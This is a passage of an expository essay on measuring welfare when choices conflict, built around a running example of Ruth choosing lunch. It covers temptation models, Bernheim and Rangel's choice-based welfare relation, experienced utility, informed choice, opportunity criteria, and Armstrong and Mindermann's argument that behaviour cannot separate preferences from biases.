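In the formula, h determines both how much cravings influence Ruth's choice and how much she loses by resisting them, but these could be separate quantities. The students who memorised seven digits may have chosen more cake because they thought less about their health, rather than because resisting became more unpleasant. If so, h describes the influence of the affective system, and the "cost" only represents that influence. The formula would still assign a cost of restraint to a student who kept to the fruit salad without a struggle.

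Ruth's lunches cannot settle the matter, because they depend only on U + hM. An observer could predict them equally well with a more general score,

U(x) + hM(x) − k·hM(a),

where a is the most tempting dish on the menu and k is a number between 0 and 1. Setting k to 1 gives V, which treats an unsatisfied craving as a loss and a satisfied one as no more than relief. Setting k to 0 treats a satisfied craving as a gain and an unsatisfied one as harmless. With h at 0.8 and all three dishes on the counter, the scores after lunch are as follows.

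| k | All three dishes | Cake removed | Only salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 8 | 10 |
| ½ | 7.2 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 10 |

When k is 0, removing the cake makes no difference and offering only salad makes Ruth worse off, as revealed preference implies. When k is ½, removing the cake helps her half as much as V implies. The observer's advice to the canteen depends on k, but the lunch records are consistent with any value of k.

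Setting k to 1 is a strong assumption about desire. The cost of restraint can be zero but never negative, so V for a dish is never higher than U. Satisfying a craving can do no more for Ruth than spare her this cost. If the canteen sells only one dish, V equals U for that dish whether she has craved it all morning or has no appetite. A pill that removed all her cravings and left U unchanged would raise V to 10 on the full menu, because she would choose the salad without effort.

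A defender of V can answer that food is less enjoyable without an appetite, so the pill would lower U as well. But then V accounts for enjoyment only as well as U does, and an observer who distrusts U because it gives too little weight to pleasure has no reason to trust V more.

### Choices between menus

Ruth's choices at breakfast can provide some of the evidence that her lunches don't. If the cake will bother her at noon even though she won't eat it, she has a reason to pick a canteen that doesn't sell it. If the cost of restraint is only a description of her behaviour, she has no such reason. This is the idea behind the theory of temptation by Gul and Pesendorfer. In their notation, the value of a menu is

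the highest u(x) + v(x) on the menu − the highest v(y) on the menu.

The function u gives Ruth's *commitment ranking*, which is how she ranks dishes when each is the only one on offer, and v gives her *temptation ranking*. If u is U and v is hM, the value of a menu is the highest value of V on it. At h = 0.8, a menu with only the sandwich is worth 8 to Ruth, one with only the cake is worth 3, and one with both is worth 3.2. She ranks the menu with both between the other two, which shows that she expects to resist the cake but to be worse off than if it weren't on the menu. A menu with salad and cake is worth 3, the same as the cake alone, so in that case she expects to give in.

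The observer can also learn how much utility she loses by resisting temptation. Suppose the canteen replaces the cake with a pastry that tempts her slightly less, with M at 9 instead of 10, and she would take the sandwich either way. The menu's value rises from 3.2 to 4. Since her lunch is the same, the increase of 0.8 must come from the weaker temptation. (To measure such differences, the theory uses choices that involve lotteries.) Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if a person sometimes resists temptation, her choices between menus put u and v on a common scale, so an observer can compare the utility she loses through restraint with the quality of her lunch. If she always gives in, the two scales are separate, and he can't work out how much utility she would have lost by resisting.

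This method also avoids V's odd treatment of desire. The commitment ranking can reflect anything Ruth cares about at breakfast, such as the pleasure of eating something she will be craving. If k is ½, a menu with only the sandwich is worth 9.6 to her, compared with 8 if k is 1. An observer who infers u from her choices doesn't have to assume that u is the deliberative utility U.

This theory gives clear answers about welfare because it assumes that a person's preferences stay the same all day. If taking the cake off the menu raises the menu's value to Ruth, she is better off without it. Other models treat temptation as a change of preferences between breakfast and noon. In those models, removing an option is never a clear improvement, because the person at noon would object. But Gul and Pesendorfer's clear answer depends on assuming that the morning's ranking of menus already gives the noon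 craving the right weight. Someone who trusts Ruth more at noon could dispute that assumption.

The theory also assumes that only the most tempting dish matters. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation could build up, so that a counter with both cake and crisps is worse than a counter with either alone. It could also be random, so that Ruth doesn't know in the morning what she will crave. The assumption that rules out these cases is called set betweenness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that it excludes plausible kinds of temptation that may matter in applications, and they propose weaker conditions. If temptations do build up, an observer who looks only at the cake will underestimate the benefit of clearing the whole counter.

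People may also want fewer options for reasons other than temptation. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) describes two earlier theories in which options that a person doesn't choose make a menu worse. In Sarver's, she anticipates regret about what she will pass up. In Kopylov's, she is tempted but also judges herself by the best option available. Such a person might want the canteen to take away the salad, since she could then eat her cake without falling short of a better option. In the lunch formula, removing the salad makes no difference if she takes the cake anyway. An observer who assumed that every wish for a smaller menu came from temptation would measure a real harm but misidentify its source, and might remove the cake instead of the salad.

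### When choosing affects how the outcome feels

Even if Ruth's wish to avoid the cake does come from temptation, her choice at breakfast may not show how she would feel if someone else removed it. She might be proud of having asked the canteen to keep the cake away from her and annoyed if the manager did it unasked. Bernheim and colleagues call this the *Non-Comparability Problem*. When people have feelings about the act of choosing, the options they choose between differ from those a planner would choose for them, even if the lunch is the same.

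In an example adapted from Kőszegi and Rabin, Norma shares money only to avoid guilt. She always splits it equally with a friend, but secretly she would love someone else to take over the decision and give her everything. Offering her the chance to hand the decision to such a person doesn't reveal this wish. She would feel responsible for accepting, so she turns the offer down and splits the money.

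The same difficulty arises when an observer sees a person make any sequence of choices, such as choosing a restaurant and then a meal. Bernheim and colleagues assume that she gets some intrinsic benefit u(x) from the final outcome x and may also have feelings about each choice along the way. They prove that for any function u, some set of feelings would produce the same choices at every stage. The observer can rule out the alternatives by assuming that the first choice has no emotional effect, but he cannot test this assumption with the data. He could add an earlier choice, such as which part of town to eat in, but he would then need the same assumption about that one. Ruth might avoid the cake because it would torment her at noon, or because turning it down at breakfast makes her feel disciplined. The manager has a reason to remove the cake without asking her only if the first explanation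 is right.

To get round this, Bernheim and colleagues ask people how each outcome makes them feel. They ran an online experiment in which participants chose how to divide money with a partner. In one of the seven games, the participant could split $4 equally or keep it all. In other rounds, a computer picked the division. Participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, sense of fairness, sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction on five-point scales. Bernheim and colleagues used the participants' own choices to estimate how much weight each feeling carried. They then applied these weights to the feelings participants reported when the computer chose, and converted the results into dollars.

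Participants were better off when the computer chose the division, whichever one it picked. The benefit averaged $1.03 for the less equal divisions and $0.37 for the more equal ones. A planner who copied people's own choices would therefore overestimate how much they gain from having an equal division imposed on them. When participants could see which division the computer had rejected, the benefit fell to $0.76 for the less equal divisions and to $0.17 for the more equal ones, where it was no longer statistically significant.

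The experiment also tested whether choices between menus solve the problem. Some participants could take a payment and leave, without the partner ever learning that there had been anything to share. Many economists treat the payment at which people are indifferent between staying and leaving as the value of the game. For the game with $2 each or $4 and nothing, this method gave $4.11, while the method based on feelings gave $5.01. Offering the exit distorted the measurement, because people felt worse about taking a payment than about receiving the same sum from the computer, and having the exit made the game itself less pleasant. The two methods disagreed in two of the three games tested this way and gave almost the same answer in the third.

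These sums were small, and guilt about a stranger differs from a craving for cake. A survey from the same project is closer to Ruth's case. It asked about raising the penalty for early withdrawals from retirement savings from 10% to 30%, to help savers control themselves. Of those surveyed, 44.0% thought they would be better off with the higher penalty if they chose it, but only 19.3% thought so if the government imposed it. The question was hypothetical, and some people may have been expressing a general dislike of mandates. Still, people who would choose a restriction for themselves may not want it imposed on them, and a planner who used voluntary commitments to estimate the benefits of compulsory ones would overstate those benefits.

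For Ruth, the method could provide evidence about k that her lunch choices do not. An observer would ask how she feels when she eats a sandwich in front of the cake and how she feels when there is no cake. If her answers are the same, the cost of restraint only describes her behaviour, at least on days like those. He would have to assume that she uses the scales the same way both times and that his questions cover the feelings that matter to her. Bernheim and colleagues tested similar assumptions in their experiment and found them reasonable, but they chose their seven questions for decisions about sharing. The observer would also have to accept their premise that people ultimately want only to feel certain ways, so that the cake's effects on her health would count only through how she will feel.

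A harder problem is where the weights come from. Bernheim and colleagues estimate them from people's choices, assuming that people choose the outcome whose expected feelings they want more. This assumption can hold even when people mispredict their feelings. But if Ruth is tired at noon and gives comfort now twice the weight of discomfort at three o'clock, the estimated weights will include that bias. The sharing experiment couldn't reveal this bias, because when a separate group rated present and future feelings one at a time, the two sets of ratings were nearly identical. With a slice of cake, the feelings differ, since pleasure comes first and regret later. The observer could estimate the weights from choices Ruth makes at breakfast, but he would first need a reason to trust those choices more than the ones she makes at noon.

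## Trusted choices, felt experience and opportunity

An observer who can't decide whether to trust Ruth's choices at breakfast or at noon can still use the points on which they agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, build a measure of welfare on this idea. In their terms, x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. "Never" covers every menu that contains both options and every choice condition that the observer accepts as evidence. If C(X, d) is what she would take from menu X under condition d, the definition is

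x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any accepted X and d with both x and y in X.

If conditions make no difference to her choices and those choices satisfy the Weak Axiom, P* ranks options the same way revealed preference does. Where her choices conflict, P* leaves the options unranked.

### Hungry orders and sated orders

Suppose the canteen takes orders a week ahead. Ruth sometimes orders next Tuesday's lunch just after eating and sometimes when she is hungry. She always picks the dish on the menu that comes first in the matching row.

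| When she orders | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after eating | salad | sandwich | cake |
| hungry | sandwich | cake | salad |

She never orders the cake when she could have the sandwich, so she unambiguously chooses the sandwich over the cake. She chooses the salad over both other dishes when she has just eaten, and either of them over the salad when she is hungry, so P* doesn't rank the salad against either. The observer can tell the canteen that giving her a sandwich instead of cake makes her better off, but he can't say the same about a salad instead of cake. If she also orders on days when she has skipped breakfast, and then chooses the cake over the sandwich, he can no longer draw the first conclusion either. Accepting more conditions can remove such conclusions but never add any.

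Ruth's hunger is a choice condition here only because she feels it when she orders. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger at the meal as part of the outcome. They suggest that one way to distinguish choice conditions from outcomes is to ask which features would remain if somebody else made the decision. If the manager orders for Ruth, she will be just as hungry when lunch arrives, but her hunger a week earlier will not have affected the order.

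An observer can use P* even when a person's choices form a cycle. In the second of the two canteen records at the start, Ruth's choices between pairs form a cycle, and she takes salad from the full menu. She never took soup when salad was available, or cake when soup was available, so P* ranks salad above soup and soup above cake. It doesn't rank salad against cake, because she took cake from the pair and salad from the full menu. For P* to form a cycle, she would also have to never take salad when cake was available. She could then take nothing from the full menu, because she would never take any dish on it when one of the others was available. As long as she takes something from every menu, P* has no cycles. The observer needs to know what she would take from the full menu, because the pairs alone would give him a cycle.

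Bernheim and Rangel also show that P* never contradicts an accepted choice. If Ruth takes a dish under an accepted condition, P* doesn't rank any other dish on that menu above it. Every other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

When the choices involve money, the conflict produces a range of values. Bernheim gives the example of Norman, who has two football tickets and will sell them for somewhere between $50 and $60, depending on how he is asked. The tickets are therefore worth at least $50 and at most $60 to him. Buying him the tickets with $45 of his own money would make him better off and spending $65 would make him worse off, but the observer can't tell whether spending $55 would make him better or worse off.

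### Which choices to set aside

To rank the salad, an observer has to ignore some of Ruth's orders. If he ignores the ones she placed when hungry, P* ranks the salad first, then the sandwich, then the cake. If he ignores the others, it ranks the sandwich first and the salad last. He can't tell from the orders which to ignore, because each row of the table is a consistent ranking.

Bernheim and Rangel consider general rules for choosing between such rows. One is to follow what the person usually does, but the answer depends on how the observer counts. Ruth could decide about next Tuesday's lunch on any of several earlier days and would choose salad on all of them, but she may make most of her actual lunch choices at the counter. A rare condition may also be the best one for choosing, for example if someone understands her options only when a doctor draws her a diagram. Another rule is to trust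 only simple choices between two options, but in Ruth's second canteen record those choices form a cycle.

They prefer to look for evidence that the person misunderstood her options. In a 2016 revision of the framework, Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misread her options or their consequences, given the information she had, and would choose differently in some setting where she doesn't misread them. In his example, Norma once looked into a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears but now remembers the pears as bananas, and she picks the yellow box. If she would pick the red box after another look, her choice was a mistake. If she would still pick the yellow box because she also likes pears better than apples, it wasn't, even though she was wrong about the contents.

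Regret alone doesn't pass this test. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may only have changed her mind, but if she says she thought it held bananas, she has identified an error. Ruth's regret at three o'clock is weaker evidence of an error than Norma's statement about the bananas, because Ruth knew what she was eating.

The observer could apply the test to the advance orders by asking Ruth, each time she orders, how much she expects to enjoy each dish, then asking on the day how much she enjoys what she eats. Suppose she predicts 9 out of 10 for the cake when hungry and 6 when she has just eaten, and usually ends up giving it a 6. Hunger then distorts her forecast in a way that would explain her orders, which gives him a reason to drop the orders she made when hungry. But if her forecasts are equally accurate in both conditions, and she just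 cares less about her health when hungry, he has no such reason and must keep both sets of orders and accept that the comparison between the cake and the salad is unsettled.

Bernheim criticises other economists for dropping choices without this kind of evidence. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that people bought less when shops displayed prices with tax included than when the till added the tax. They assumed that shoppers were making mistakes when the tags left out the tax. Bernheim points out that shoppers in their own survey knew about the taxes. The new tags may have changed how much shoppers minded paying, for instance because seeing a separate tax makes them think about handing money to the government. Showing that the original purchases were mistakes would require evidence that shoppers didn't have the tax in mind when they bought.

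Loewenstein and Haisley are sceptical of brain scans, one source of evidence that Bernheim and Rangel propose. Some legitimate pleasures drive out rational thought, and are sometimes more enjoyable for it. Loewenstein and Haisley doubt that a scan could distinguish these from impulses that harm the person. They expect that analysts would in practice drop whichever choices they think lead to less happiness in the long run, and so rely on experienced utility without measuring it. Factual questions like the ones for Norma avoid this problem, but they can detect only misunderstandings.

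Ruth may not misunderstand anything when she chooses her lunch at noon. If she knows how the cake will make her feel and affect her health, the observer has to accept her noon choice along with her breakfast plan, and P* doesn't rank the two dishes. Bernheim is content with this result. He objects to the long-run criterion as a general rule, because one could equally say that people are happiest living in the moment and think too much when they plan. He makes an exception for addiction, where he and Rangel cite evidence that drugs disrupt the brain system that learns which cues predict a reward.

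His later paper also changes the reason for relying on choice. He and Rangel argued in 2008 that an observer could respect choices simply because they are choices, but in 2016 he argued that people are the best judges of their own well-being when they understand their options. Like the critics of the inner rational agent, he doubts that people already have a complete set of true preferences. He thinks they weigh up the different sides of their experience when they have to choose, and may do it differently in different settings. If so, no further evidence would reveal which of Ruth's orders expresses what she really wants.

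Leaving conflicts unresolved matters less in some applications than this suggests. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov studied the default contribution to employers' retirement plans. Workers stick with the default so often that they behave as if opting out were extremely costly, but in other conditions the apparent cost might be close to zero. The best default doesn't depend heavily on which figure the analyst uses, because only workers who opt out bear the cost, and they are mostly the ones for whom it seems to be low.

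### Experience as people live it

Experienced utility is how good or bad a person's experience is as she lives it. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who did most to revive the idea, contrasts it with *decision utility*, which economists infer from choices. An observer can measure experienced utility without knowing what the person chose, so he can use it to judge whether she chose well. He can't use revealed preference or P* to judge a choice he has already accepted as evidence.

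To compare Ruth's lunches, he could have her phone ask every hour how she feels on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Lunch | 12:00 | 1:00 | 2:00 | 3:00 | 4:00 | 5:00 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 33 |
| salad | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 35 |

If the days were otherwise alike, the salad was better for her by 2 points. This total gives every hour the same weight. If noon should count double because that was when she most needed comfort, the cake scores higher, 42 to 40. Bernheim objects to such measures because ratings of separate moments don't show how to weigh one moment against another. The observer has to supply the weights or infer them from Ruth's choices.

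The choice between the two kinds of utility matters in health care. Health economists often count benefits in *quality-adjusted life-years*, where a year of poor health is worth some fraction of a year of full health. To find the fraction, they may use a *time trade-off*, in which people say how much of their life they would give up to be free of a condition. In Britain and most other places, they ask the general public. Kahneman (2008) argued in a lecture that sighted people's answers to such a question about blindness measure fear. Patients often give substantially different answers.

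But patients adapt to their conditions, which creates a problem for experienced utility. Loewenstein and Haisley cite a study in which dialysis patients, when asked at random times of day how they felt, reported about as much happiness as healthy people did. An observer who went by these reports alone would conclude that kidney failure had done them no lasting harm.

Loewenstein and Haisley also cite a study of people with a colostomy, an operation that leaves the bowel emptying into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. They report that these patients were about as happy as people without a colostomy, yet were willing to give up 15% of their remaining life, or three years out of 20, to have normal bowel function.

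*Misremembering colostomies?*, by Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, studied 195 people who had had a colostomy and 567 members of the public. Surgeons had since reversed the operation for 100 of the patients. These former patients put a much lower value on life with a colostomy than current patients did, even though they had lived with one.

Perhaps current patients feel as good as other people but care about something besides how they feel, such as privacy or being able to travel easily. In that case, experienced utility leaves out part of what matters to them. Perhaps they feel worse but use the scale differently, so that 7 out of 10 has come to mean a good day for someone with a colostomy. Then the measurement is wrong, but experienced utility could still be the right standard. Or perhaps asking patients about the colostomy makes them think about it more than usual, so they overestimate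 how much better life would be without it, and the 15% is too high.

Bernheim prefers the second explanation, partly because patients are often willing to pay a lot to reverse the operation, but that fits the other explanations too. Former patients' reports don't show which explanation is right either, because they may accurately remember something that current patients have stopped noticing, or they may remember mainly the worst days. More ratings wouldn't help without further assumptions, since a change in how someone feels and a change in how she uses the scale can produce the same numbers. Asking patients at random moments reduces memory errors, but they still have to decide what a 7 means.

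People may also give answers that don't reflect how they feel. In pilot surveys by Bernheim and Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, though lower ratings were common when people described an earlier time. The wording of the question matters too. Norma may say at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, but still choose soda because she has to drive home. If "happier" means only how she will feel for the next hour, her answer is true but a poor guide to which drink is better for her.

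Bernheim would use reported feelings to predict what people would choose if they could. Nobody can buy a lower risk of oil spills for herself, for example, but an economist can estimate how much money people would give up for a cleaner environment from how their reported well-being varies with their surroundings and income. Bernheim doesn't have to decide whether "happiness" or "life satisfaction" is the right question, because he can use both as predictors. But his approach loses the main advantage of experienced utility, its independence from choice.

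### Informing the chooser

An observer could still use people's choices to judge what is good for them, but first make sure that they know what they are choosing. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) discusses this standard without endorsing it. Meeting the standard can take more than written information. Loewenstein and Haisley describe a programme that gives teenagers at risk of pregnancy a doll that needs constant attention, because facts about childcare may not convey what looking after a baby is like.

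The observer then has to decide how to inform people, and his decision can change what they choose. If regular exercise lowers the risk of a disease from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, he can truthfully say that it halves the risk or that it prevents one case in 10,000 people. The first version will probably persuade more people to exercise. Loewenstein and Haisley conclude that he needs some independent idea of what is good for people before he can choose between the versions, but informed choice was supposed to provide that idea.

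Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi found in an experiment on financial education that better-informed people don't always choose better. Bernheim explains their method with two investments. One is $10 that grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. The first comes to about $23.97 ($10 × 1.06¹⁵), so the two are almost identical. Suppose Norman would pay $14 for the second but only $11 for the first, and a test shows that he doesn't understand compound interest. His $11 valuation is then probably a mistake, and he could lose up to $3 of value by turning down the first investment at a price just above $11.

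The researchers gave some participants lessons in compound interest and then compared what they would pay for simple and complicated versions of the same investments. The main lesson greatly improved people's understanding, and they valued the complicated versions more highly, as expected if they had been underestimating compound growth. Yet their choices were no better overall. People responded more to the motivational parts of the lesson than to the mathematics, so they raised their valuations whether or not these had been too low. Someone who looked only at test scores, or only at the direction in which choices moved, would have judged the lesson a success.

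Information helps people even less when they already understand what they are doing. Loewenstein and Haisley distinguish mistakes caused by poor information from failures of self-control, in which people knowingly act against their own long-term interests, as many smokers do. An observer also can't use informed choice to judge which lunch is better for Ruth, since she knows both dishes at breakfast and at noon.

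He might try to make the information more vivid. A visit to a cancer ward could put a smoker off cigarettes when a leaflet has failed. But if the visit worked by frightening her, he would have to explain why a choice made out of fear is better evidence of what is good for her than one made out of craving.

### Counting opportunities

Robert Sugden's *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) ranks a person's opportunities instead of outcomes. The more outcomes she can choose from, the better her position, whatever she goes on to choose. One menu is at least as good as another if it contains everything on the other menu. A canteen with salad and cake therefore gives Ruth more opportunity than one with salad alone, even if she always regrets the cake. An observer can apply this rule without knowing what she prefers or whether she has stable preferences.

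The rule can't rank two menus when each contains something that the other lacks. If the canteen replaces the cake with a sandwich, Ruth gains one opportunity and loses another. To rank the menus, an observer would have to decide how much each dish is worth to Ruth, which brings back the problem of inferring her preferences.

The opportunity criterion also conflicts with evidence that more options can be worse. When the canteen removes a cake that Ruth would have resisted, V rises but her opportunities shrink. Bernheim and Rangel give another example, loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. A shopper buys strawberry jam when the shop has just one other flavour, but buys nothing when it has thirty. The opportunity criterion ranks the larger selection higher. P* does not rank strawberry jam against no jam, because she has taken each when the other was available. If the thirty flavours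 merely overwhelmed her, she would have done better in the smaller shop.

The criterion is more appealing when people have several reasonable ways to pursue the same goal. Thoma's Cookie Monster and his cousin differ only in their attitude to risk. Someone who offers each of them both the certain cookies and the gamble doesn't have to decide which attitude is correct. But the criterion doesn't help a person who asks which option would be better for her. Bernheim counts it among the more radical departures from standard welfare economics. I think it is best understood as an account of what institutions should provide, since Ruth could have every opportunity and still have a miserable afternoon.

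The *capabilities approach* of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum also looks at what people are able to do, but it gives particular importance to things like health, education and a political voice. Sen worried that people in poverty learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so their satisfied desires and reported happiness can make a deprived life look good. The colostomy patients' ratings raise a similar worry. An observer who counts normal bodily function as a capability can treat its loss as a harm however happy the patients say they are. Loewenstein and Haisley object that policymakers are unlikely to agree on which capabilities to include or how to weigh them.

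### When to intervene

Loewenstein and Haisley find problems with each of these measures and propose a practical rule instead. They think even policies that steer people without restricting them are justified only where it is relatively easy to tell what would make people better off. They accept three kinds of case as meeting this standard.

One is *dominance*, where some option is better than the person's choice in at least one respect and worse in none. For example, some employers match what their workers put into a retirement plan. A worker past retirement age can contribute, receive the match and withdraw both the next day without penalty. If she doesn't, she turns down free money. Judging this a mistake still assumes that she prefers more money to less and that the paperwork isn't a serious burden, but few people would dispute either assumption.

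Another is a clearly bad outcome that nobody intends. Loewenstein and Haisley cite a study by Skiba and Tobacman of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that borrowers repay from their next wages. The study compared applicants on either side of the lender's cut-off for approval and found that those who got the loan were more likely to file for bankruptcy later. An observer can think that bankruptcy is bad for people without having a complete theory of welfare, but also needs to consider what the loan paid for, since some borrowers may have used it to avoid eviction.

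In the remaining case, people set themselves a goal when calm and then fail to act on it. Loewenstein and Haisley give the example of employees who decide that they would be better off without soda machines at work. The company could remove the machines or adjust them to serve only employees who had signed up in advance. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel, Loewenstein and Haisley treat what people say they want as evidence even when their choices contradict it. A single slice of cake is neither a dominated choice nor a disaster for Ruth, so this last condition is the only one that could justify helping her avoid it.

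Bernheim and Rangel object to letting people settle their own conflicts in this way. When Ruth decides at breakfast that her breakfast choice should count, she is again choosing at a distance from the cake. Her decision can't show whether people judge better at a distance or when the food is in front of them, because someone who trusts her more at noon will distrust both of her breakfast decisions. The observer could ask her which of those decisions should count, but he would then have to justify relying on that answer, and the same problem would arise at every further level. Her answers at different levels might also contradict one another. Adding her answers to the evidence for P* can't resolve the conflict unless he also drops her noon choice.

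Loewenstein and Haisley's third condition, that people don't set their goals in the heat of the moment, assumes the point in dispute, so it fails to answer the objection as a theory of what is good for Ruth. It is easier to defend as a rule for when to offer help. If the canteen lets her lock in her order at breakfast and her judgement at breakfast is wrong, she misses some cake she would have enjoyed, and she can stop using the lock. Removing the cake for everyone would also affect people who never asked for help. Some people who want a restriction may still not want it imposed on them, as the survey on retirement savings found. What employees choose for themselves when calm is therefore better evidence for offering a lock than for taking away the soda machines.

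## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more data would not tell an observer which of Ruth's choices to trust. They suppose that he knows what she would do in every possible situation, which is far more than he could ever know in practice. He wants to divide this behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her biases. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with her behaviour if applying p to R produces exactly what she does.

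### Many explanations of the same lunches

Any reward function is compatible with Ruth's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces what she actually does. This is true even of a reward function that values only soup. Her behaviour can rule out some combinations of reward function and planner, such as valuing only soup and being perfectly rational, but it can't rule out any reward function on its own.

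Suppose Ruth takes salad whenever she is rested and cake whenever she is tired. Most people would say that she wants the salad both times and that tiredness gets in the way. These pairs fit equally well:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| rational: takes the dish with the highest reward | 1 for salad when rested and cake when tired, 0 otherwise |
| perverse: takes the dish with the lowest reward | −1 for salad when rested and cake when tired, 0 otherwise |
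| habit: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

The rational Ruth never makes a mistake, the perverse Ruth always does, and the Ruth of pure habit has nothing to be mistaken about.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are milder. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change their ranking. If Ruth were known to be rational, watching her in more situations would narrow down what she wants. Here the observer has already seen what she does in every situation, so more observation can't separate her preferences from her biases.

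This matters for a program that orders lunch for her. If each dish is worth between −1 and 1 and the program always orders salad, she could lose 2 units a day, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin would limit the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implying that no strategy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum if any reward function might be the true one.

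A program that works with probabilities has the same difficulty. To judge how well a reward function explains the lunches, it has to average over planners:

P(behaviour | R) = Σ P(behaviour | R, p) P(p).

Someone has to supply P(p), the probability of each planner before any lunches are observed. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

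### Choosing the simplest pair

When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise by measuring a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

The program for the simplest compatible pair, whatever that pair is, becomes a program for Ruth's behaviour with one short extra instruction: "apply the planner to the reward function". Another short instruction turns the program for her behaviour into one of the odd pairs. For the habit pair, the instruction is to produce that behaviour regardless of reward and set every reward to zero. For the rational pair, it is to give a reward of 1 to whatever she would do and then choose the action with the highest reward. Each odd pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer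 than the simplest pair.

The argument also applies to the sign of the reward function. If we take the planner-reward pair that most people would accept for Ruth, multiply every reward by −1, and have the planner reverse the sign again before it acts, her behaviour stays the same and the program changes by only a few symbols. Simplicity therefore does little to help the observer tell what Ruth wants from what she most wants to avoid.

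The proof assumes a programming language that can express the steps above briefly, as ordinary languages can. Without this assumption, someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the right pair, making that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Measuring only one half of the pair doesn't remove it either, because the habit pair has the simplest possible reward function and the other two have very simple planners.

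The argument so far shows that the odd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Occam's razor favours them over the right pair only if the right pair is considerably more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. One of their reasons is that the right pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair would have to include the size of each effect. Another reason is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person when the wording or order of questions changes. Choosing one set of judgements therefore takes information that Ruth's behaviour may not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have long looked for a simple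 method of separating aims from errors and have not found one.

### Is the right pair too complex?

Critics reply that these reasons show only that the right pair is complex. Ruth's behaviour is complex too, and the question is whether the right pair is longer than the shortest program for her behaviour. That program may represent her aims and biases and use them to calculate what she will do. If so, the habit pair would be slightly longer than the right pair, because its program would have to build the right pair to work out her habits and then discard it.

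A standard way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve a pair's probability for each extra bit in its program. If the programs for the habit pair and the right pair differ by 20 bits, the pair with the shorter program starts out about a million times more probable. Ruth's lunches can't change these odds, because both pairs predict the same lunches. Nobody can check which program is shorter, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

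The critics also think the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but someone could instead propose that the universe began empty, with a single "law" that lists every event in order. If simplicity can rule out that theory, it is unclear why it couldn't also rule out the habit pair.

One answer is that physicists want to predict events, including what would happen in circumstances that never arise. The observer already has all such predictions about Ruth and wants to know her preferences as well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories always make the same predictions, no data can change their relative probability, and either one works equally well for prediction. But the choice between them matters a great deal for a program that orders Ruth's lunch, because the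 pair with the reversed sign predicts her behaviour perfectly and would have the program order whatever she likes least.

The critics are right that the conjecture needs a better argument, but their own hypothesis doesn't solve the problem of the sign, because a program that maximises benefits is about as long as one that minimises harms. Also, the shortest description of Ruth's behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward function. If it contains habits, moods, forecasts and ideals, someone will have to decide which of these a helper should serve and which it should correct.

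People judge every day which of each other's choices reflect preferences and which reflect biases, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others want and what counts as sensible behaviour. Kőszegi and Rabin make one such assumption, that the woman betting on coins wants more money.

Examining how someone makes a decision may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand that only one other hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, having concluded from his confidence that he does hold it. Either aim explains the call, though they are opposites.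 Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence. But they would still need to establish that the quantity they labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, because the brain doesn't label its own quantities.

### What better data can fix

In practice, few observers worry that Ruth might be perverse. They assume a plausible model of her and then get some of its details wrong. Suppose the canteen sells only salad and cake, and Ruth chooses according to the cost-of-restraint model with a noise of one. The cake is 7 units worse than the salad in U and 10 units stronger in M. The logarithm of the odds that she takes the cake is then

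ln(P(cake)/P(salad)) = −7 + 10h.

On days when she is rested and h is 0.2, this comes to −5, and she takes the cake on about 0.7% of those days. When she is tired and h is 1.5, it comes to 8, and she takes it almost every time.

An observer who knows both values of h can calculate the differences in M and U. The log odds rise by 13 when h rises by 1.3, so the difference in M is 13 / 1.3 = 10. The difference in U is then −5 − 0.2 × 10 = −7.

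Now suppose he doesn't know h and has to assume its values. Each of the following assumptions reproduces the log odds of −5 and 8 exactly.

| Assumption | h when rested | h when tired | Cake minus salad in U | Cake minus salad in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the true values | 0.2 | 1.5 | −7 | 10 |
| no affective influence when rested | 0 | 1.3 | −5 | 10 |
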